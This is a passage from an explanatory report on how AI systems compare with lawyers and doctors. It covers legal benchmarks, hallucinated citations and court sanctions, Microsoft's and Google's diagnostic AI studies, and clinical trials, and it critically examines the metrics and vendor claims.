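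These reasons justify using GDPval to measure progress across many kinds of office work, but not to decide whom to replace, and the GDPval paper explicitly warns against basing hiring or firing on the results. Employers can learn more by testing a system on their own work, as Epoch AI did in November 2026 with six models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI is one employer with demanding research work, and its standard is not the same as beating one professional's version of a task. Still, a buyer who had seen only a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% might not have expected this result.

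## Testing AI on legal work

GDPval's public set has only five tasks for lawyers, so a claim about legal work needs tests built for law. In 2025 tests, AI tools beat practising lawyers at answering questions about documents, summarising them and researching the law, but lawyers were better at revising contracts and searching company filings. A good average score doesn't show that a tool is safe to rely on, because a single mistake can make a piece of legal work fail.

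### Why legal answers are hard to grade

The right answer to a legal question depends on where and when someone asks it. One question in Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) was how many US states require a uniform application for hospital financial assistance. The answer was three in March 2025, but it became two when Colorado's law expired on July 1. The testers collected responses that month, and ChatGPT correctly found two states with laws in effect.

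Trained graders also disagree, sometimes by more than the raw figures suggest. For Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, law students checked debt collection cases against a list of legal requirements. On whether the evidence supported the balance owed, they agreed 92% of the time. But most cases met the requirement, so a lot of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

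kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.50, which implies chance agreement of about 84%. The students therefore achieved only half of the possible improvement over chance.

Finally, one serious mistake can outweigh many correct answers. A judge may throw out a brief with 19 sound citations and one invented case, even though 95% of its citations are sound. A Tel Aviv court dismissed a claim in January 2026 after a lawyer cited one fabricated case, according to a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that a court in Alabama ordered a lawyer to pay opposing counsel more than $55,000 for the time they had spent on AI fabrications.

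### AI against lawyers on seven tasks

Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, from February 2025, tested four products: Harvey Assistant, Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. Large law firms supplied the questions and model answers. Cognia Law, a legal services company, recruited "average" independent lawyers, who had two weeks to answer the questions without generative AI. The lawyers thought they were working for an ordinary client.

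An AI judge compared each response with the model answer and marked each required point as a pass or a fail. For most tasks, the score was the share of points passed.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool | Other AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | Harvey 94.8% | CoCounsel 89.6%, Oliver 74.0%, Vincent AI 72.7% |
| Summarising a document | 50.3% | CoCounsel 77.2% | Harvey 72.1%, Oliver 62.4%, Vincent AI 58.9% |
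| Analysing a court transcript | 53.7% | Harvey 77.8% | Vincent AI 64.8% |
| Extracting passages | 71.1% | Harvey 75.1% | CoCounsel 73.2%, Vincent AI 69.2%, Oliver 64.0% |
| Building a chronology | 80.2% | Harvey 80.2% | CoCounsel 78.0%, Oliver 66.9% |
| Redlining (revising a contract or explaining changes to it) | 79.7% | Harvey 59.4% or 65.0% | Vincent AI 53.6% |
| Searching EDGAR, the US database of company filings | 70.1% | Oliver 55.2% | None |

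Vals AI reports Harvey's redlining score as both 59.4% and 65.0%. The lower figure is probably right, because 41 of the task's 69 points is 59.4%, while no whole number of points gives 65.0%. The lawyers scored higher than both figures.

Some of the other gaps are too small to mean much. Vals AI reports a margin of 5.2 percentage points for the lawyers' 70.1% score on document questions. That is one standard error for the 77 points checked, √(0.701 × 0.299 / 77), so a 95% confidence interval would be about twice as wide. Harvey's lead of 25 percentage points on that task is far too large to be luck, but its lead of 4 on extracting passages could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since several of the points checked often come from the same question.

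The scoring also favoured thorough answers. When asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach, the lawyers correctly said yes but left out that the other side sometimes had time to fix the problem first. All the AI tools mentioned it. That omission could have badly hurt a client, so the lost marks seem fair. In other cases a client may want a short answer, and the lawyers didn't know who would read their work or why. They took almost 39 minutes per answer on average, compared with roughly half a minute to six minutes for the tools.

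Vendors chose their tasks and could withdraw any product before publication. LexisNexis withdrew from this part of the study after Vals AI had written the report. Harvey withdrew from the EDGAR task, and vLex withdrew from the chronology task. A vendor has most reason to withdraw when it expects a bad score, so the published results probably make legal AI look better than it was. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant was its customer.

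### AI against lawyers on legal research

The second Vals AI study, published in October 2025, covered only legal research and used human graders. An American law firm supplied lawyers experienced in research, who answered 200 questions and could use any tool except generative AI. Vals AI later discarded one question because it contained an error. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each response without knowing who had produced it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

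The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, while the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised products (80%) but cited weaker sources. Alexi, one of the tested vendors, reports that the lawyers' accuracy was 71% and advertises its own 80% as a "13% relative improvement" with less malpractice risk.

The scoring rules don't support that reassurance about risk. A response can get full marks for accuracy and presentation but only one of three points for sources because some of its citations don't support the answer. It would score 50 for accuracy, 13 for sources and 10 for presentation, for a total of 73%, which is above the lawyers' average. A lawyer who filed it unchecked could be in serious trouble. Buyers should therefore ask how many responses contained a bad citation, since an average score doesn't show this.

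The lawyers scored higher than the AI products on four of the ten question types. On a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers understood that it concerned securities and scored 100%, while some AI products treated it as a real estate question. But on a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, the lawyers scored 18% because they barely discussed the exceptions, while every AI product scored at least 80%.

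One of the study's more striking findings is inconsistent with its overall scores. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 percentage points, and that when the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. Those figures would put AI about 21 points ahead overall, but its lead was 5 to 9 points. Vals AI must have calculated the margins differently, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

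LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis didn't opt in to the benchmark and that vLex withdrew before publication. Its results therefore provide no evidence about the legal research products most American lawyers know best.

Vals AI seems to have dropped the comparison with lawyers in its newer legal tests. Its *Immigration Bench* (2026) ranks models on 262 questions written by experts, and Claude Fable 5.1 led in October with 75.4%. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that 23 models tested on ordinary people's civil legal problems met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services.

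### The "hallucination-free" claim

In 2023 and 2024, the main legal research companies advertised that their AI tools largely or entirely avoided hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The companies relied on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and a language model uses the retrieved documents to write an answer.

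*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study, tested these claims with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't afterward select the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

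The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support what it said. This definition covers more than invented cases. When asked about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, LexisNexis's tool offered a real case by another judge. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the company's sense, but the answer was wrong.

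| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows why the headline rate can mislead. Ask Practical Law AI seldom gave a complete answer, yet its headline rate makes it seem as reliable as Lexis+ AI.

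The first version of the study didn't include Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters, which owns both Westlaw and Practical Law, complained in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a job it wasn't meant to do. The complaint had some merit, because that tool searches only the company's own guides and articles. But the company had refused the researchers' three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It then agreed to give them access. The researchers ran the same questions in late May 2024, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

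Part of that gap may be due to length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more room for errors. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's and kept its own error rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained an error.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of question its customers rarely or never asked. Magesh and colleagues agree that their questions weren't a representative sample, so 33% shouldn't be treated as the error rate in everyday use. But the response is a poor defence of the advertising, because a company that says its product avoids hallucinations shouldn't need customers to stick to the usual questions.

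LexisNexis objected that its own data suggested a much lower rate, and said it had released an improved version in late April, just after the researchers finished testing the old one. It also explained that "linked" meant only that users could click through to the source. It later promoted the study under the headline *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That product was Ask Practical Law AI, and Lexis+ AI's rate was only about 1.5 times that of the Westlaw tool.

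### Error rates since 2024

Those rates describe products from spring 2024 and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. Newer tests measure different things, so they can't show how much those tools have improved.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Lawyers who pay for the best models of December 2026 may do much better, but many people who represent themselves use free models.

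These are rates per citation, while the Stanford study's are per answer. In a document with ten citations, a 6.57% error rate means a 49% chance of at least one error, if errors are independent. At 1.23%, the chance is 12%. Errors may well cluster in particular documents, which would lower both chances. But Liu and colleagues didn't count real cases cited for claims they don't support, so the total error rate is higher.

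When tested on catching these errors, GPT-5 with access to search tools found 84.4% of those planted in excerpts from legal briefs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was 55.0%. This implies that only about 41% of its warnings were right, so a lawyer using it would spend a lot of time on false alarms and still miss some errors.

Searching a trusted set of documents doesn't solve the problem either. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), experienced defenders put 100 questions to Google's NotebookLM, which had access to relevant briefs, and found problems in 66% of the responses. These included incomplete answers and missed legal nuances as well as hallucinations, so the figure isn't comparable with the Stanford rates.

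### Experiments on people working with AI

Lawyers usually check and edit what AI produces, so a buyer may care more about how well lawyers work with AI than how well the AI works alone. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the work blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

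Schwarcz and other colleagues tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or writing to a client. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. This time both tools significantly improved quality. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Vincent AI mainly increased speed, while o1-preview did more for quality, especially depth of analysis. But o1-preview also introduced some hallucinations into the students' work, whereas students using Vincent AI produced about as many as students using no AI.

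A later trial tested whether using AI stops people from learning. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved the overall performance of about 100 students by nearly 60%, and that those who had used it early on understood the legal principles no worse afterwards.

When someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment to the company suing them. Los Angeles gets up to 30,000 requests for these judgments a year, and its research attorneys spend about four minutes on each. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant that checks the files against seven legal requirements and quotes its evidence. In their 2026 randomised trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster.

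The court's staff might benefit more than the students did, because the students had more time and resources for the work. But the staff might benefit less if four minutes is too short to check the assistant's quotations.

These trials support the claim that AI helps a junior person do better work faster, but not the claim that an AI system performs like a lawyer, because the comparison included no experienced lawyers.

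### Court records of invented citations

Charlotin's database is the best-known record of what happens when people don't check AI output used in court cases. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. Vaquill (2026), a company that blogs about the database, reported 2,184 as of October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

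The total roughly tripled in under ten months, but AI tools may not have become less reliable. More people may be using them for court documents, judges may be getting better at spotting fakes, and more people may be sending cases to Charlotin.

Nobody can turn the total into an error rate without knowing how many court filings used AI. The 1,492 failures would be a rate of 1.5% if Americans had used AI for 100,000 court filings, and 0.015% if they had used it for 10 million. The number of failures is uncertain too, because the database misses every fake that no one noticed or that a judge didn't mention.

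It also mixes very different users. Of 50 decisions it listed from mid-to-late January 2026, 30 involved people representing themselves, 18 involved lawyers, one involved a prosecutor, and one involved a judge. These numbers can't show whether lawyers are more careful, since nobody knows how often each group uses AI.

To get a usable rate of citation errors, researchers could draw filings at random, check every citation and find out which filings used AI. They could then compare the rate in those filings with the rate in filings written without AI, since people make citation errors too. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues report that their system found more than ten typos in briefs from before 2022.

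The database does prove that AI tools invent legal authorities in real cases and that some lawyers cite them in court filings. That is enough to refute a claim that AI tools never invent authorities, and it gives law firms sufficient reason to check every citation.

### What a study of case outcomes would record

The 2026 default judgment study comes close to measuring case outcomes. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have denied judgment in 4% because of defects and reduced the amount in another 10%. But the trial measured how accurately students reviewed old files, and it did not change the outcome of any debtor's case.

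The next step would be to randomly assign new cases to review with or without the assistant. The researchers would record whether the court granted judgment and for how much, then have independent lawyers check each decision against the law. They would also need to follow the cases for months, because a company whose case was rejected could correct its paperwork, file again and have the debtor's wages garnished.

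Studies of AI that advises clients directly are harder, because winning isn't the same as good legal work. A tool that helps landlords win more evictions may be helping them win cases they should lose. Lawyers would need to rate the strength of each case before anyone gets advice, so that researchers could compare the result with what the client could reasonably have expected. Researchers should also record missed deadlines, legal costs, sanctions and whether the client ever collected the money. They must include people who give up halfway in the results, since a tool that discourages clients with difficult cases would otherwise seem to have an excellent record.

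## Comparing AI with doctors on cases and in conversation

Testers in medicine have an advantage over testers in law, because a biopsy or a blood culture often settles what was wrong with the patient. Medical studies differ mainly in who gathers the facts. They range from tests where a doctor has already written up the case to tests where someone without medical training has to describe symptoms to a chatbot and decide what to do with the answer. AI systems have beaten doctors by wide margins in tests close to the first kind. In a Boston clinic, experts rated an AI system's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors'. But people who used chatbots on their own did no better than people who looked for help wherever they liked.

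### Finished write-ups

A test that gives an AI system a finished case write-up doesn't examine many of the decisions behind it, because a doctor has already made them. For example, the doctor decided to ask about travel, ordered the right scan and left out the many findings that proved irrelevant.

In spring 2026, a paper in *Science* compared OpenAI's o1 with physicians on hard diagnostic reasoning tasks, including real emergency department cases. The model consistently did better, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Angelo's *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (2026) put the result more strongly, with the remark "We're already at the ceiling" in the headline. epocrates concludes only that such models may now give good second opinions, especially early in a case when information is limited,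 and that they should remain an aid to doctors until researchers have tested them prospectively.

The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. Written records are a fair test of second opinions, which usually come after someone has taken and recorded the patient's history, but a poor test of a system that has to question the patient itself.

Even on written cases, AI looks best when judged on the final diagnosis. The study by Rao and colleagues, in which 21 models usually got the final diagnosis right once they had all the facts, also scored them on earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses and choosing tests. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) explains that the main measure was the area of a polygon whose corners are a model's scores on five parts of clinical reasoning. One weak score therefore lowers the total. The measure also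 looks harsher than an average, because area grows with the square of a shape's size, so a model that scored 80% on all five parts would fill only 64% of the chart.

### Cases revealed on request

Microsoft's benchmark makes the doctor or AI system ask for the facts. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how they turned 304 consecutive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, into interactive ones:

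1. The doctor or AI system gets two or three sentences. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever and respiratory failure, with cloudy patches on his chest images.
2. It may then ask questions or order tests, but it must be specific. "Blood work" is too vague.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case file, supplies only the findings requested. It refuses to interpret them or give hints.
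4. The doctor or AI system commits to one diagnosis, and a second language model, the judge, compares it with the published answer.

Doctors and models often ordered tests that the published case never mentioned. The gatekeeper at first replied "Not Available", which revealed that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues changed it to invent a plausible result consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had leaked the diagnosis. This is reassuring about individual replies, but a reviewer who reads them one at a time could miss a pattern that builds up over a whole case.

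The judge marks each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay much the same. Doctors checked 112 of its decisions and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict. Errors in marking therefore can't explain much of the gap between AI and doctors.

Each case also has a price. A round of questions costs $300, like a visit to a doctor, and the tests cost what a large US health system charged in 2023. This discourages a system from ordering every scan available. The preprint's results show why accuracy and cost belong together:

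| Doctor or system (2025) | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference material | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, cost-conscious version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 85.5% score and the cost savings reported for Microsoft's MAI-DxO system come from two different versions. The version that scored 85.5% spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors, while the version that spent about a fifth less than the doctors scored 79.9%.

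MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors, who debate before each step. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another picks tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check for mistakes. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells an example from the *Science* paper about a patient with months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve damage and gave a vague explanation combining several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet almost without fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. The researchers picked this case to illustrate how the debate can help, so it provides little evidence of how often it does.

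Most of the lead over doctors seems to come from the underlying model. In the table, o3 alone is within 1.3 percentage points of the cost-conscious MAI-DxO, whose main benefit was cutting costs by about 70%. The debate added an average of 11 points of accuracy across models from several companies. Much of the improvement in the *Science* paper's data also came from stronger models, according to Сизов (2026) in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a report for a Ukrainian news site. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

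These newer models may have been trained on the test cases. In 2025, Nori and colleagues held out the 56 most recent of the 304 cases, many of which the journal had published after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, so its training data could include all 304.

### The doctors and patients in Microsoft's test

The 21 doctors in the 2025 comparison had no textbooks or web search, and according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, they couldn't refer patients to specialists either. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object to these artificial conditions and say that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions.

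The objection to the conditions the doctors worked under is much stronger than the objection to the number of doctors. If the 21 doctors' individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, their average would have a standard error of 15/√21, or about 3.3 points, which is far smaller than the 60-point gap. But reference material did improve doctors' scores. In the *Science* paper, they scored 36% with it and 22% without it, while MAI-DxO scored 83%.

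Adding doctors who could use references answered the objection to the conditions, but the comparison still lacks specialists. Сизов reports that King told TechCrunch the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between demand for medical expertise and its supply. If patients can't get an appointment with a specialist, a generalist with a web browser is a realistic comparator. In a large teaching hospital, the comparator should be the team that would take the case.

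The choice of patients is a bigger problem, because they all came from a journal's case series and so had something worth publishing. The Stack asked whether the test was about "Finding zebras, not recognising horses", where zebras are rare diseases and horses are common ones. Nori and colleagues point out that the final diagnoses include common ones such as Covid-19 pneumonia, but a common disease usually gets into such a series because it looked like something else.

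A test set without healthy patients can't show how often a system would raise a false alarm. Suppose 50 of 10,000 tired patients have a rare disease, and a system detects it in 80% of them but also wrongly suspects it in 5% of the other patients. The system would find 40 real cases and raise false alarms for about 500 people, so only about 7% of its alarms would be right. A test built from published cases would include only the 50 patients with the disease, so its results would show the 80% success rate but none of the false alarms.

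The *Science* paper partly answers this objection with records from a US database of emergency admissions. On these records, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The gap is smaller than on the journal cases, mostly because the doctors did better, as would be expected if the patients were more like those they usually treat. However, the records cover only patients ill enough to be admitted, so they still leave out people who come in worried and are sent home with minor treatment.

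A June 2026 evaluation of MIRA, an autonomous agent, also used emergency records. These are closer to ordinary practice than a journal's hardest puzzles, but like all old records, they only contain results for tests that staff ordered. If the agent requests any other test, the evaluator must either refuse or invent a result.

### Patients played by actors

A gatekeeper replies in tidy clinical language, whereas actors playing patients make the conversation part of the test. Medical schools have long used such actors to examine students. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Tu and colleagues, 2025) used them to test AMIE, Google's system for medical conversations. In each of 159 scenarios, an actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, without being told which was which.

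AMIE diagnosed the cases more accurately than the doctors did. Specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. The design was good because AMIE and the doctors both had to get the facts by questioning the same actors.

The main weakness is the text chat. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that doctors rarely consult this way, whereas a chatbot always does. A doctor who is kind in person may seem curt when typing under time pressure, and many of the measures assessed manner. The test supports the claim that AMIE is better than doctors at text consultations with actors, but not the claim that it is better at in-person visits, where the doctor can hear the patient's breathing and press on the sore spot.

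Google has since run simulations of care over several visits and of cases that include material other than text. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMIE again did about as well as the doctors, and in some respects better. It also lists what actors can't fully reproduce, such as anxiety, trouble with technology and symptoms that don't follow a script.

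### Real patients in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues then tried AMIE with patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Each patient had booked an urgent care visit and chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the problem and ended by listing possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor got the transcript and a summary before the visit.

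The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits in those months, and 114 people began the study's chat. Of these, 100 completed it, and 98 of the 100 also saw a doctor. The researchers excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and took only English speakers who could use a computer or tablet rather than a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits, but only 39% of the participants were known to be 50 or older. The results therefore apply to a fairly easy group of patients.

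Even so, the patients did things that scripted patients don't. Two turned out to want help with something other than the complaint on the clinic's schedule, and their real problems were ones the study excluded.

**Safety.** A physician watched every conversation over a video link and could stop it if, for example, AMIE's advice seemed dangerous or the patient became distressed. No physician had to do so, which is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare but serious harm. The physicians stepped in with comments three times, once to check for a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. They also spoke to every patient afterwards to clear up any mistakes. The study therefore supports using AMIE while a doctor watches, but not using it autonomously.

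**Diagnosis.** Eight weeks after each visit, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's chart and decided on the final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients:

| Where the final diagnosis appeared | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First on AMIE's list | 55 | 56% |
| Among the first three | 73 | 75% |
| Among the first seven | 88 | 90% |

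The right figure depends on the use. A doctor who wants to avoid overlooking something can work with a list of seven. A patient with no doctor to ask will probably focus on the first item or the scariest one, so 56% is closer to the relevant figure.

The final diagnoses are less reliable than those in Microsoft's test. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, often because the problem went away by itself. The chart then recorded the doctor's opinion, and the doctor may have read AMIE's list before forming it. If AMIE suggested a strained muscle and the doctor wrote down a strained muscle, the study would count AMIE as right. AMIE scored somewhat higher with these 52 patients, possibly because the doctors had seen its list or because the complaints were simpler. Its accuracy remained high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed.

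Eight physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from AMIE and the doctors without knowing whose they were, with three raters for each patient. AMIE tended to write longer lists, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length. They also had a language model put the treatment plans into one template. When the raters guessed the source, they were right 59% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%), so the blinding worked fairly well.

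The raters found no significant difference between the AI and the doctors in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, though this does not prove they were equal. They rated the doctors' plans significantly better on practicality and cost. This is plausible, since a local doctor is likely to know which scans a patient can get soon and which drugs the insurer will cover.

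It is hard to say which side the comparison favoured. The doctors had AMIE's transcript, so their work may include AMIE's ideas, although in 16 of 60 survey replies the doctor was reported not to have had a chance to look at it. The doctors could also examine the patient, while AMIE had only a chat. But the researchers took the doctors' diagnoses from their notes, which busy doctors don't write for a panel to judge. A fair test of AMIE against doctors would need some doctors who never saw its output.

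The study also had no control group of patients who saw a doctor without chatting to AMIE first. Doctors said that AMIE helped them prepare, and patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat, but neither result shows that the visits went better than usual. Brodeur and colleagues call it a feasibility study, and it does show that the arrangement is feasible. After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the replies had become too slow, so the 90% figure covers both models.

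Microsoft plans its next test at the same medical center. Reuters reports that MAI-DxO will help decide how urgently patients in emergency waiting rooms need care. They will include people with nothing seriously wrong, whom Microsoft's earlier tests left out.

### Members of the public using a chatbot alone

In the Boston study, physicians judged the list that AMIE produced but didn't test what the patients understood from it, which is what matters for someone using a chatbot at home with no appointment.

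*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Bean and colleagues, reports a randomised study of whether LLMs help people assess medical scenarios. The 1,298 participants were given written scenarios from a set of ten and had to say what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as whether to seek urgent care. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used any source they liked.

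| | Models alone, on average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

On both measures, people with a chatbot did no better than the control group.

Accuracy at naming conditions was at least 60 percentage points lower when people used the models than when the models were tested alone. Some of the drop may have come from users leaving out the important symptom, and some from users picking another condition when the model mentioned the right one among several. The drop was much smaller for choosing a course of action, but the models weren't very good at that even when tested alone. A developer who tested only the models would have found them excellent at naming conditions and had no warning that users might omit symptoms or pick the wrong condition.

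Bean and colleagues also found that neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted these failures. This is a serious problem for developers, who increasingly test one language model by having another play the patient. A simulated patient has the full case description and answers the question it was asked, whereas a real patient may mention a headache, forget to mention a stiff neck, and end the conversation early.

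The result has two limitations. The participants were acting out a scenario, and people may describe their own pain better or worse than symptoms they have just read about. All three models also date from 2024, and a newer model that asks more follow-up questions could leave a much smaller gap between its accuracy alone and the accuracy of its users' conclusions. AMIE, which runs on a 2025 model and is built to ask such questions, got enough information from real patients to produce good lists. The 34.5% therefore shouldn't be quoted as the success rate of people who use a chatbot in December 2026. The study's method still applies, and a company that offers medical advice to the public should randomly assign ordinary people to use either its current product or their usual sources, then score their conclusions.

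### AI alone against doctors who have AI

Doctors using a model can also be less accurate than the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, in addition to their usual resources. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt from the researchers, scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't use it. The confidence interval for that difference was wide, from 2 to 30 points, because there were only six cases.

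Google found the same order when it tested an earlier version of AMIE on hard journal cases. The system alone included the right diagnosis among its first ten suggestions in 59.1% of cases, compared with 51.7% for clinicians who could consult it and 44.4% for clinicians who could use only search and other standard resources.

One likely reason is that doctors didn't ask the models for much. In Google's trial, clinicians typed a median of two questions per case, averaging about nine words each, while the system on its own got the entire write-up. A doctor who asks "causes of high calcium" will get a textbook answer, even if the model would have solved the case from the full write-up. Doctors may also reject a correct suggestion because they have already made up their minds. Software that reads the whole record automatically would fix the first problem but not the second.

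AI alone doesn't always outscore doctors who use it, though. In a later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 physicians cases about treatment and other decisions that follow a diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Such decisions often require weighing a patient's wishes against the risks, so doctors may have had more to contribute.

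These trials show that a hospital can't assume a doctor with a chatbot will be as accurate as the better of the two alone, so it should test the combination it means to use. If its doctors perform no better with the system than without it, the hospital has gained nothing for its licence fee, however well the model does alone. Some people go further and read the trials as a case for removing the doctor.

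The trials are much weaker evidence for autonomous use. A doctor had already examined each patient and written the case, so even the "AI alone" results depended on a doctor's work. The scores also treat most errors alike. In an invented example, a system working alone gets 90% of cases right and makes a potentially fatal mistake in 2%, while doctors using it get 80% right but make such a mistake in only 0.5%. The system has the better score, but in 10,000 patients it would make 150 more potentially fatal mistakes. In reality, doctors using the system could instead make more of these mistakes, by overruling it when it would have saved someone. To find out, researchers would have to count dangerous errors separately for the system alone and for doctors using it, starting with patients whose cases nobody has written up.

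## Measuring outcomes in clinics

A field trial can show whether such errors affect patients, because it follows people treated with and without the AI system after they go home. In the trials so far, AI has improved clinicians' notes, shortened consultations and let a Swedish screening programme use far fewer radiologist readings without missing more cancers. But a large Kenyan trial of a chatbot-style assistant did not find that patients had better outcomes with it.

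### How a field trial works

Researchers have to decide whether to randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising patients gives the most information per patient, and it suits a system that does its work before the clinician gets involved. It works poorly for a tool that advises a clinician all day, because clinicians learn from the advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports this happening with AI Consult, an assistant used at clinics in Nairobi. The share of visits in which the tool's first check found a serious problem fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see its alerts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who couldn't. If each clinician had used the tool for only half of their patients, the other half would have benefited too, and the trial would have understated the tool's effect.

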